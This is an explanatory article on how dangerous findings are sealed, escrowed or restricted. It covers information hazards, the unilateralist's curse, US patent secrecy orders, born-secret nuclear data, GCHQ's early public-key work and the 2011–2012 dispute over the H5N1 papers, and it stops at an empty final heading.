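# Sealed, escrowed and restricted findings about dangerous capabilities

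## What a sealed finding is and why people make them

A sealed finding is a record showing that something dangerous can be done. A named holder keeps it from everyone else. The danger may come from a germ, a piece of software, a weapon design or an AI model. People make these records when they need to know whether it can be done but fear what others would do with the answer.

A company may suspect that its product could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Its engineers could test the product to find out, but a written record of what they learned would help an attacker. If the company doesn't test, which lawyers call wilful blindness when it is deliberate, its customers remain at risk from a flaw that someone else may find. It can test the product and publish the results. Or it can have the product tested and seal the finding, so that a few people know the details and the public gets a summary,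 a warning or nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced in December that they had sealed their findings about weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

Safety reports from American chemical plants pose an older version of the problem. Plant operators must tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what an accidental chemical release could do to the surrounding area, and the same information could help someone choose a target. According to EPA's *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), government studies required by a 1999 law found that public access would give plants a reason to prevent accidents, but that an internet database would raise the risk of deliberate releases. Officials therefore put paper copies in at least 50 reading rooms and only the less sensitive data online. They also set up a service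 that tells anyone who submits an address whether it might lie in a danger zone, without showing the analysis behind the answer. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*, updated in July 2026, still lists the reading rooms and the address check.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the underlying worry in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

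Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea creates an idea hazard if a developer can work out the rest. Drawing attention to a potent possibility that is already public creates an attention hazard, because an adversary who faces countless ways of doing harm would otherwise have to search for a good one. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites reporting that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

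### Sealing, escrow and restricted circulation

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A toy company sells diaries with locks. One of its designers discovers that a common household object opens all of the locks, and she writes a note about it.

If the company puts the note in its safe, it has sealed the finding. The company alone decides when, if ever, anyone else reads the note. If the company instead gives the note to a notary who must publish it on 1 June, or sooner if the company closes, the note is in escrow. Neither the company nor the notary can hold it back once the condition is met. In restricted circulation, the company sends the note to the twelve shops that stock the diary, after each shop has promised not to pass it on. More people can then act on the finding or leak it.

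Holders often combine these. The company could seal the note, brief the shops and leave a copy with the notary in case it goes bankrupt.

### Four layers of a finding

A finding has four layers: its existence, its severity, the method, and the artefact that does the damage, such as a genetic sequence, a circuit, or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The diary company can release any one of these without the others.

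Suppose a company that makes locked diaries discovers a trick for opening them. It can announce only that the locks have a fault, so owners can move their secrets elsewhere, though they can't tell whether the fault is trivial. It can tell a consumer regulator how serious the fault is: anyone can open any of the 40,000 diaries in five seconds without leaving a scratch. It can explain the trick to rival lockmakers, who need the method to check their own designs, without supplying a tool. It can also lend out the tool without revealing the method. For example, a journalist can push a locked diary into a closed box and see it come out open, which confirms that the finding is real without showing how the trick works.

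However, disclosing one layer can reveal another. A skilled reader of the method can build the tool, and anyone who takes the tool apart learns the method. Disclosing even the top layer carries a risk. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed.

Researchers who write about AI make similar distinctions. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list outputs that a team can publish separately, from basic insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. Without code or tools, less capable attackers and defenders both find the research harder to apply. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to share high-level insights from risk models widely and reserve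 detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing for a dangerous capability, which can be a matter of shared interest, from techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system, which could be risky to share.

### Five questions about any arrangement

Five questions cover most of the important differences between arrangements for holding findings. The table lists the answers for the chemical-plant reports, with the visitor rules taken from EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*.

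| Question | Chemical-plant reports |
|---|---|
| What is deposited? | Each plant's analysis of what an accidental release could do off site |
| Who holds it? | EPA and the Justice Department, along with some state and local emergency bodies |
| Who may see it? | Anyone with photo identification, for up to 10 plants a month, plus plants that could affect the area where the visitor lives or works; notes allowed, copies forbidden |
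| What ends the secrecy? | No fixed date; a plant may publish its own analysis, and some have |
| How can outsiders tell that the finding is real? | They can go and read it |

If the holder of a finding shows it to nobody, outsiders have only the holder's word for it, and the holder may be mistaken, exaggerating or bluffing.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure that would answer most of the five questions in writing. A committee with at least one outside expert would state who could misuse the material and how, how much harm is plausible, and whether redaction (publishing with the dangerous parts removed) or controlled access would suffice. It would also have to set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A public log would show the kinds of material withheld, the review date and the names of the people who signed. Readers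 could contest the decision before a new committee, but they still could not check the science. The procedure would therefore hold people accountable for restricting a finding without proving that the finding is true.

### The case for openness

Scientists publish by default. The sociologist Robert Merton counted open sharing and organised scepticism among the norms of science, and scepticism depends on sharing because colleagues can't test findings they haven't seen.

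In 2013, for example, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, type H, that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. Because there was no known antidote, they asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. Lewis and colleagues write that this looked responsible but also limited the number of groups able to work on a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original report on how different the sequence was and whether antitoxins worked. The danger was smaller than the researchers had feared, and withholding the sequence probably delayed that discovery.

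Openness can also help defenders. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published. Others said it had shown that a vaccine alone would not be enough and had prompted work on smallpox drugs.

A scientist who seals a result may also lose priority, the credit for publishing first, to the next person who finds it, and universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers.

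Accountability may be the weightiest consideration because it applies even when the holder of a finding is right about the science. Bostrom, who takes information hazards very seriously, concedes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes chiefly from access to classified material. Navaie similarly worries that, in AI research, an exception for hazardous information could become cover for withholding information selectively. A company allowed to withhold dangerous results can also withhold embarrassing ones by calling them dangerous.

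### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction starts from the risk of misuse, and its strength depends on who the likely attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe reason that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A state with world-class laboratories may find the result anyway, and a person with no training can do little with it. Lewis and colleagues similarly hold that sharing an easily discovered hazard is fairly safe when the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, but risky when they are many and unskilled, because the discovery may be the one step they could not take alone.

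Secrecy also gives people time to fix a problem, where it can be fixed. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically, and attackers are quite likely to find the flaw themselves. Both facts favour disclosure once the company has been warned. Other problems are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Some viruses have no vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore caution AI researchers against copying the habits of software security, and suspect that openness does less for security in AI than in software.

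Publication is also hard to undo. A holder can release a secret later, but *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist can let a hazard out irretrievably. This favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, provided that somebody uses the time to resolve the uncertainty. With botulinum toxin H, the people who could have done so lacked the data.

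Rules have often left no option between publishing research openly and keeping it secret. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes a 1985 US directive that left fundamental research either open or classified. The 2011–2012 dispute over two bird flu papers exposed this gap. Navaie's scheme for AI safety research has four levels: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release, in which researchers disclose at once that the finding exists and why they are holding it.

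### The unilateralist's curse

A restriction works only if everyone who could publish goes along with it. Suppose five locksmiths have each discovered the diary trick, and each cares only about the owners of the diaries. Four conclude that publishing it would do more harm than good and keep quiet. The fifth disagrees and posts a video, so the trick becomes public despite the others' restraint. When many people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides the outcome, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

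In the model, the true value of publishing, *V*, is negative, so publication is a mistake. Each of *N* people, none of them selfish or biased, estimates *V* with a random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. If each has a probability *p* of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *V* at −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. The risk of a mistaken release is then about 50% with four people and over 80% with ten.

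Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy shielded policy from public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

They suggest several remedies. The people involved can pool their reasoning, although discussing a hazardous finding may itself be the disclosure in dispute. They can hold a majority vote or defer to an institution. Or each person can privately set a higher threshold for publishing, by asking how valuable publication would be if everyone else had judged the finding too dangerous to publish. In one version of the model, someone deciding alone should publish if their estimate of that value is positive,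 but each of two people should publish only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1.

The obvious objection is that lone dissenters have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history had everyone followed it, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* bases its case against them on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess boldness was useful. The result also depends on who gets a vote, since Ellsberg might have won among the public.

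The same effect can favour secrecy. If every member of a group can block a release, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will hold back findings it ought to publish. A committee that requires unanimous consent to unseal a finding has this bias, however careful its members are.

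## Secrecy orders on patents

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. The patent office publishes the description, and in return the inventor gets a temporary monopoly. If the invention is dangerous, the description may be dangerous too. The United States issued secrecy orders on patent applications in both world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the practice into peacetime. Someone who discloses an invention in violation of an order can go to prison, whereas voluntary restraint fails when one person chooses to disclose.

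### From application to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) discusses a 1971 edition that covered chemical warfare agents, solar generators and inflatable boats. Few private inventors would have guessed that the last two were on the list. Britain released a similar list in 2008 with few redactions, so Nestor questions whether the American government needs to redact as much as it does.

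If the commissioner of patents thinks that publishing a private inventor's application might harm national security, the defence agencies may inspect it. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgement for the file. *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the commissioner to order secrecy if an agency concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security". If the government has a property interest in the invention, for example because it paid for the work, the agency need only believe that publication might do harm.

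The patent office described three types of order in USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025):

- Type 1 orders control exports. The inventor can still share the technical data for legitimate business at home, and can apply for patents in certain other countries.
- Type 2 orders put the application under the same rules as any other classified document.
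- Type 3 orders, called general secrecy orders, cover whatever the other types don't fit, including requests from agencies outside the Defense Department.

When an application is under a secrecy order, examiners keep working on it until it is ready for grant, and then stop. If an agency shows that the examination itself might put the national interest at risk, the commissioner seals the file.

### Penalties, compensation and release

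Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, anyone who knowingly and wilfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, and the inventor then loses every claim against the government. Inventors need a licence to file in another country within six months of filing at home, so they can't avoid the order by filing abroad.

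The inventor can claim compensation for the damage that secrecy causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor can apply once the patent office has found that the application would otherwise be ready for grant. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on a sum, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor must sue for anything more.

In practice few inventors get that far. They have to prove what they would have earned from a product that the order kept off the market. A congressional report in 1980 found the right to compensation "more illusory than real", and Nestor sees little reason to revise that judgement. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, did get paid, settling for $63,000 in December 2015, according to court papers listed in *Invention Secrecy*,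 a collection kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group.

An order lasts one year, but it can be renewed any number of times if the agency that asked for it affirms each time that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or declared national emergency, orders stay in force without renewal until a year after hostilities end or six months after the emergency does. The emergency President Truman declared in 1950 kept orders in force without annual renewal until 1979.

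The commissioner may rescind an order when the agency reports that disclosure would no longer do harm. An inventor can petition for this, but the USPTO forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides. The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year for rescission, and about 20 for permission to disclose or for a change to the order. The numbers are probably low partly because most orders fall on government employees and contractors, who have less to gain from publishing.

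### How long an order lasts

At the end of fiscal 2024, on 30 September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in effect. The patent office had issued 356 new orders during the year and rescinded 40, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy asked for 168 of the new orders and the Air Force for 113. Type 1 orders made up 145 of the new ones, so a good part of this secrecy is export control.

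The evidence for fiscal 2025 is weaker. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, puts the total at 6,543. An unsigned web page, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), gives 102 new orders and 30 rescissions for 2025, though it is dated a year earlier. The figures are consistent, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543.

| Fiscal year | In effect at start | New | Rescinded | Share rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
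|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,784 | 85 | 77 | 1.33% | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,878 | 45 | 8 | 0.14% | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,915 | 61 | 0 | 0% | 29 |
| 2022 | 5,976 | 87 | 6 | 0.10% | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,057 | 125 | 27 | 0.45% | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,155 | 356 | 40 | 0.65% | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,471 | 102 | 30 | 0.46% | 18 |

The rescissions give a rough idea of how long an order lasts. In fiscal 2024 the patent office rescinded 40 of the 6,155 orders in effect at the start of the year, or about 0.65%. If every order had that chance of ending each year, the average order would last a little over 150 years (1 ÷ 0.0065), and half would still be in force after about 106 years.

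The rescission rate varies widely. In 2018 the office rescinded 77 of 5,784 orders, which implies that an order lasts about 75 years on average. In 2021 it rescinded none. From 2020 to 2024 the rate was about 0.27% a year, which implies an average of some 370 years.

These figures show how rarely agencies lift secrecy orders, even though they must make a fresh decision every year. The patent office received an application for a cipher machine in 1936 but did not grant the patent until 2000, when the technology was long obsolete. The figures are not forecasts, though, because agencies may drop some orders within months and leave others in place for decades, and a change of policy could release thousands at once.

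Release may also come too late for the inventor. The Federation of American Scientists asked the patent office whether anyone had patented the inventions released in 2018, and the office had no record of any such patents. Six such patents do appear in 2014 and three in 2015.

### Private inventors and free speech

A secrecy order on a private inventor whose work involved no government money or support is called a "John Doe" order. Such orders are rare. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the usual number of secrecy orders of all kinds at about 50 among 600,000 applications a year, although fiscal 2024 brought seven times as many. John Doe orders made up half of the new orders in 2018 and none in 2024, so the recent surge did not come from such inventors.

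The objection to John Doe orders is that they are prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech in advance. American courts distrust these more than punishment after the fact. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, which the government itself had written and classified. Nestor argues that it should be even harder for the government to silence an inventor about an idea the government never owned. Nestor concedes that some inventions are probably dangerous enough to justify a restraint. The act could therefore be constitutional in general and still violate a particular inventor's rights.

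Inventors have great difficulty getting a court to consider whether a secrecy order violates the First Amendment. While an order is in force, the evidence is secret, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to exclude it or to have the case dismissed. Once the order ends, the inventor is free to speak and has no continuing injury for a court to remedy. The Damnjanovics argued that the order on their invention violated the First Amendment, but the court declined to hear the argument because the government had already lifted the order. Nestor found essentially no other case in which an inventor had properly made the claim. The Federation of American Scientists had reported in 2013 that nobody seemed to have brought one.

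Nestor proposes letting inventors bring the claim after an order ends, and improving how courts can hear it while the material is still secret. A federal appeals court had already held in 1958 that an inventor's suit for compensation could go ahead in closed court if that posed no serious risk of exposing military secrets.

An inventor who wants secrecy gets no more help from the law. In 2007 a man who believed he had found a cheap way to enrich uranium asked for a secrecy order on his own application. The Defense and Energy departments refused. He sued, and the court found the danger too remote and general for him to bring the case.

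### Cryptography in 1978

In April 1978 the patent office issued two secrecy orders at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. One covered a patent application for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other covered an application by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle for the Phasorphone, which scrambled voices on telephones and radios so that eavesdroppers could not understand them.

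Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later blamed the order on a bureaucratic mistake. Nicolai and his partners took their case to the press, and the NSA gave way that autumn. The orders were also hard to defend because academics were already publishing on cryptography, and no law required them to ask the NSA first. Nestor quotes Inman as saying in 1979 that a secrecy order would have been out of the question if the inventor had published in a journal instead of applying for a patent.

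Inman then looked for a way to see academic papers before they were published. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group of researchers and officials. In 1981 the group recommended voluntary review. Authors could send manuscripts to the NSA, which could ask them to change or withhold something, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought any such restraint would harm research.

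Only some researchers sent the NSA their papers. The arrangement let the agency read those papers before publication and explain its concerns to the authors. The agency could not use it to stop an author who was determined to publish, or to learn about papers that researchers chose not to send.

### Born secret

The law is stricter for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, rewritten in 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. A secrecy order applies only after an inventor files a patent application, but a physicist with no government ties could in principle create restricted data, even by combining facts from public sources. This is one reason AI companies turn to government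 laboratories to test what information about nuclear weapons their models can produce.

The government tested the rule in court in 1979, when it learned that *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had used public sources and interviews, but the Energy Department argued that the article was still restricted data. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He reasoned that blocking the article by mistake would curtail freedom of the press, but allowing it by mistake could contribute to a nuclear war.

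The magazine appealed. While the appeal was pending, researchers found that official reports with related information were on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. After these disclosures, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

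The injunction delayed the article by about six months. The lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than a small political magazine could have, and it gave readers reason to think Morland had got something right. The appeals court never ruled on whether the government can forbid people to publish what they have worked out for themselves, so the born-secret rule remains in force and largely untested.

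### What GCHQ kept secret

British intelligence discovered what is now called public-key cryptography itself, so it had no need to silence outsiders. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proposed that the recipient could instead publish a key for locking messages and keep private a different key for unlocking them. He did not know how to build such a system. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in 1973, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a method for two strangers to agree on a shared key in public.

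GCHQ kept this work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key agreement like Williamson's. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described a system essentially the same as Cocks's. They did not know about the British work. GCHQ had the idea about six years earlier and a working system about four years earlier.

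GCHQ did not acknowledge the discovery until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. The agency may have wanted to hide how much its staff had known and when, but its secrecy had not kept the method from anyone for two decades, because students could find it in textbooks. Ellis wrote in 1987 that cryptographers normally got permission to reveal such work only for historical accuracy, and only once secrecy clearly had no further benefit. Under such a rule, the agency holding the secret decides whether to release it, and anyone who wants disclosure must show that secrecy no longer helps.

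Independent rediscovery limits what secrecy can achieve. Three discoveries in one field are too few to suggest a general rate of rediscovery, though researchers have since measured the rate for software flaws. The GCHQ case does show that the holder of a secret may not notice, or may not care, that the secret has lost its value.

### What compulsion achieves and costs

Compulsory secrecy can work. The economist Daniel Gross studied the roughly 11,000 American patent applications placed under secrecy orders in the Second World War, and found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view. But the war made secrecy easier, because inventors had strong reasons to cooperate and everyone expected the orders to end with the fighting.

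In peacetime, a secrecy order binds fewer of the people who could make or reveal a discovery. It doesn't bind a foreign laboratory that makes the same discovery, or an American who never applies for a patent. Nestor points to a further gap, which widened in 2013 when a change in patent law took effect. An inventor can publish an invention anywhere in the world and still apply for an American patent within a year. Publishing first can help the inventor, because a rival's later disclosure then does not count against the application. The details may therefore already be public when the patent office sees the invention. An order suits an invention that is hard to reproduce and whose maker needs a patent to profit from it. When several groups are about to reach the same idea, as in cryptography in the 1970s, an order delays disclosure by a few years at best.

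Gross found that the wartime secrecy orders reduced and delayed later invention that would have built on the hidden work. In 2023, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues compared inventions under secrecy orders with similar ones that were free to circulate, and reported that five years of secrecy was associated with about 45% fewer citations in later patents. The citations did not catch up after the orders ended, so even a temporary order may permanently reduce an invention's influence. However, citations are an imperfect measure of influence, and the inventions that agencies choose to hide may differ from others in ways that matching can't correct for.

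An order without a real end date makes this worse, because the agency loses almost nothing by renewing it. The agency takes the blame if it releases something harmful, but the inventor and the public are the ones who lose out when something harmless stays secret. Nobody outside the government sees the reasons for renewal, and the agency also decides the inventor's petition. An annual review can easily become a formality under those conditions.

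The end of the war in 1945 gave officials a reason to review all the secrecy orders, and the patent office rescinded more than 6,500 of them. In the five years to 2024, it rescinded 81. Congress could restore some of that pressure to review orders by having each one lapse after a fixed number of years unless a reviewer outside the agency agreed to extend it. The agency could still keep a dangerous invention secret if it persuaded the reviewer that the danger remained.

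## The 2011–2012 dispute over the bird flu papers

The US government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, but it has no similar power over a biology paper. When officials learned in 2011 that two journals were about to publish research on making a deadly flu virus more contagious, they could only ask the editors to leave out the dangerous details. The editors were willing to do so if scientists who needed the details could still get them. Nobody built a system for sharing them, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

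### What the two teams found

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them. By January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with confirmed infections, according to *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus, 2012). Scientists had long worried that the virus might evolve to spread from person to person, but nobody knew whether it could.

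Two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) investigated whether H5N1 bird flu could become contagious among people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team produced a virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. The results suggested that H5N1 could do so among people, but did not establish how likely this was in nature or how a modified virus would behave in humans.

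Fouchier had partly described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so the existence of the finding was never secret. The dispute was about the method and the exact genetic changes, which would help someone recreate the virus.

People also disagreed about how severe the modified virus was. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute that paid for the research, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in April 2012 that ferrets had not died after catching the virus from one another, contrary to what many believed (*Biological Security*, 2012). Thomas Inglesby, a physician who directed a biosecurity centre, told the same hearing that Fouchier's virus killed ferrets when researchers infected them directly, as natural H5N1 does. He said he had seen no public evidence that it would be any milder in people.

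### The request to redact

Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, an American journal, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*, a British one. NIH did not know the results could be dangerous until the papers were submitted, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The review therefore began after the experiments were over, when the papers were nearly ready to print.

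The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) what to do. Its members are about two dozen scientists, lawyers and public health experts. The government created the board in 2004, after letters laced with anthrax killed five people. It can only give advice, and only when asked. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that Paul Keim, the board's chair, said it had reviewed six papers in its history. Two of them, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and the board had let them be published with some added text about the benefits of the research.

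This time the members agreed unanimously that the journals should not publish the papers in full. They split over what to do instead, and a majority chose redaction. NIH announced the advice in a press release on 20 December 2011 (reprinted in Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, *Official Statements*, 2013). The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions, leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and add an explanation of the safety measures and the possible benefits. Its members wrote in January that they had never given such advice about work in the life sciences. They thought the potential harm was unusually large, and hoped that the result alone would be enough to make governments prepare.

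The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees NIH, passed the advice on as a request. *Balancing scientific freedom and national security* (2012) summarises an article by two Georgetown professors, John Kraemer and Lawrence Gostin, who argued that the request did not violate the First Amendment. However, they preferred a fair and transparent process run by research organisations to government limits.

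Both journals agreed in principle to publish redacted versions, but only if the government found a way to give the full papers to the researchers and health officials who needed them. The government said it was working on this.

### The pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and stop experimenting with the viruses they had already made. US government agencies joined them. The researchers later extended the pause, which lasted until January 2013.

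The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, Keim and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and the redacted papers under tight security. The group concluded that the details would help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and might help with vaccines. It also concluded that redaction would not work for these two papers, because nobody had a practical way to share the details confidentially with the people who needed them, and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out the missing details.

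The participants therefore favoured full publication, after a delay for a safety review and a campaign to explain the research to the public. Butler reported in *Nature* that most of them were flu researchers (*Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*), who had more reason than most to value the data. The US government did not change its position straight away, but NIH asked the authors to revise their papers to include the information they had presented in Geneva, and asked the board to review the papers again.

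### The March vote

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March. Its members questioned Fouchier for more than two hours, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and heard a classified briefing from intelligence officials. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The votes differed mainly because Kawaoka's team had worked with less virulent strains.

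NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasoning. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, because the changes they described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data could improve surveillance, and that withholding it could damage the international cooperation that pandemic planning depends on. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that its benefits for surveillance were uncertain and distant.

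Even the majority attached conditions. Fouchier had to clarify several scientific points and leave out any additional information that would help someone build a virus with both properties.

The government accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a timeline from the National Academies. Counting from the December announcement, the request for redaction delayed the details of Kawaoka's paper by about four and a half months and Fouchier's by about six. A court delayed *The Progressive* by a similar length of time in 1979, but here the delay was voluntary until the Dutch government intervened.

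### Why nobody built the access system

The five questions that describe any arrangement for holding a finding show how little of this one existed.

| Question | The proposed H5N1 access system |
|---|---|
| What is deposited? | The methods and detailed results cut from the two papers |
| Who holds it? | Never settled |
| Who may see it? | People with a "legitimate need", never defined |
| What ends the secrecy? | No date or condition |
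| How can outsiders tell that the finding is real? | Approved scientists could read the full papers |

Nobody had clear responsibility for the system. Keim said that distributing the details was "not our job" and suggested that the health department might do it, perhaps with guidance from the White House. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario in 2007 and concluded that officials would need a way to send such information to a vetted group. He told Scientific American that they had informed the board, to no effect.

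The group with a good reason to see the details was also very large. Fouchier and colleagues wanted to include the health services of every country where H5N1 had recently infected people or animals, and listed 16 countries and territories, among them China, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Vietnam. An American agency running the system would have had to decide whether to send Iran a method that it considered too dangerous to publish. Fouchier and colleagues also wanted to include international reference laboratories, companies developing tests, vaccines and drugs, and research laboratories that might otherwise create a dangerous variant without realising it. Each additional recipient would have made the system more useful but also made the details harder to keep secret.

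A country that supplied flu viruses and was then barred from the results might stop supplying them. In 2011, after four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted an agreement under which countries share samples of flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits, such as vaccines. The two teams had obtained their samples through WHO's network before the agreement took effect.

Withholding the papers also created a problem under export law. The United States restricts the export of some technical information as well as equipment, but exempts fundamental research that scientists share openly. Researchers who agree to limit access lose the exemption. According to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), a public radio report, the teams could no longer discuss their work freely with colleagues abroad once publication was on hold. Foreign experts who attended the board's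 March meeting needed special licences from both the American and the Dutch governments to read the revised papers, and had to return their paper copies. Under American rules, even sharing restricted information with a foreign scientist inside the United States can count as an export.

The authors could therefore have published their findings to the whole world without a licence, but might have needed many licences to share them with a few hundred approved scientists. Burns (2012), on a blog about export law, asked whether a few people can turn sensitive material into exempt research just by choosing to publish it. If they can, the exemption benefits the least cautious person who holds the information, even though the same law burdens everyone who tries to share it carefully.

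Freedom-of-information law posed a further risk. Anyone can request records from a US federal agency, and the national security exemption covers only formally classified information. An agency that held the details as unclassified files would have needed other grounds to refuse a request, and if it had classified them, it could not have sent them to most of the foreign laboratories that needed them. This is an inference from the text of the law. WHO and the board mentioned legal obstacles only in general terms, so it is unclear how much this one mattered.

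It may also have been too late to keep the details secret. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who supported stricter oversight of such research, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. Scientists routinely discuss results at seminars and conferences before they publish. The Congressional Research Service noted that an access system would also need penalties for passing the details on, including in later papers that built on them.

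The Congressional Research Service thought the government might overcome the obstacles to an access system if it invested enough, and pointed out that the government already checked the credentials of scientists who wanted to handle certain dangerous germs. In 2025, researchers set up such a system for data on AI-designed toxins. But officials had 100 days between the December 2011 announcement and the board's second meeting, which was probably too little time to appoint a holder, agree on rules with more than a dozen governments and change how export law applied.

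After the dispute, *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting key details or limiting access to them again, but *Science*'s editors still supported an international system for information too sensitive to publish.

### How much the details would have helped an attacker

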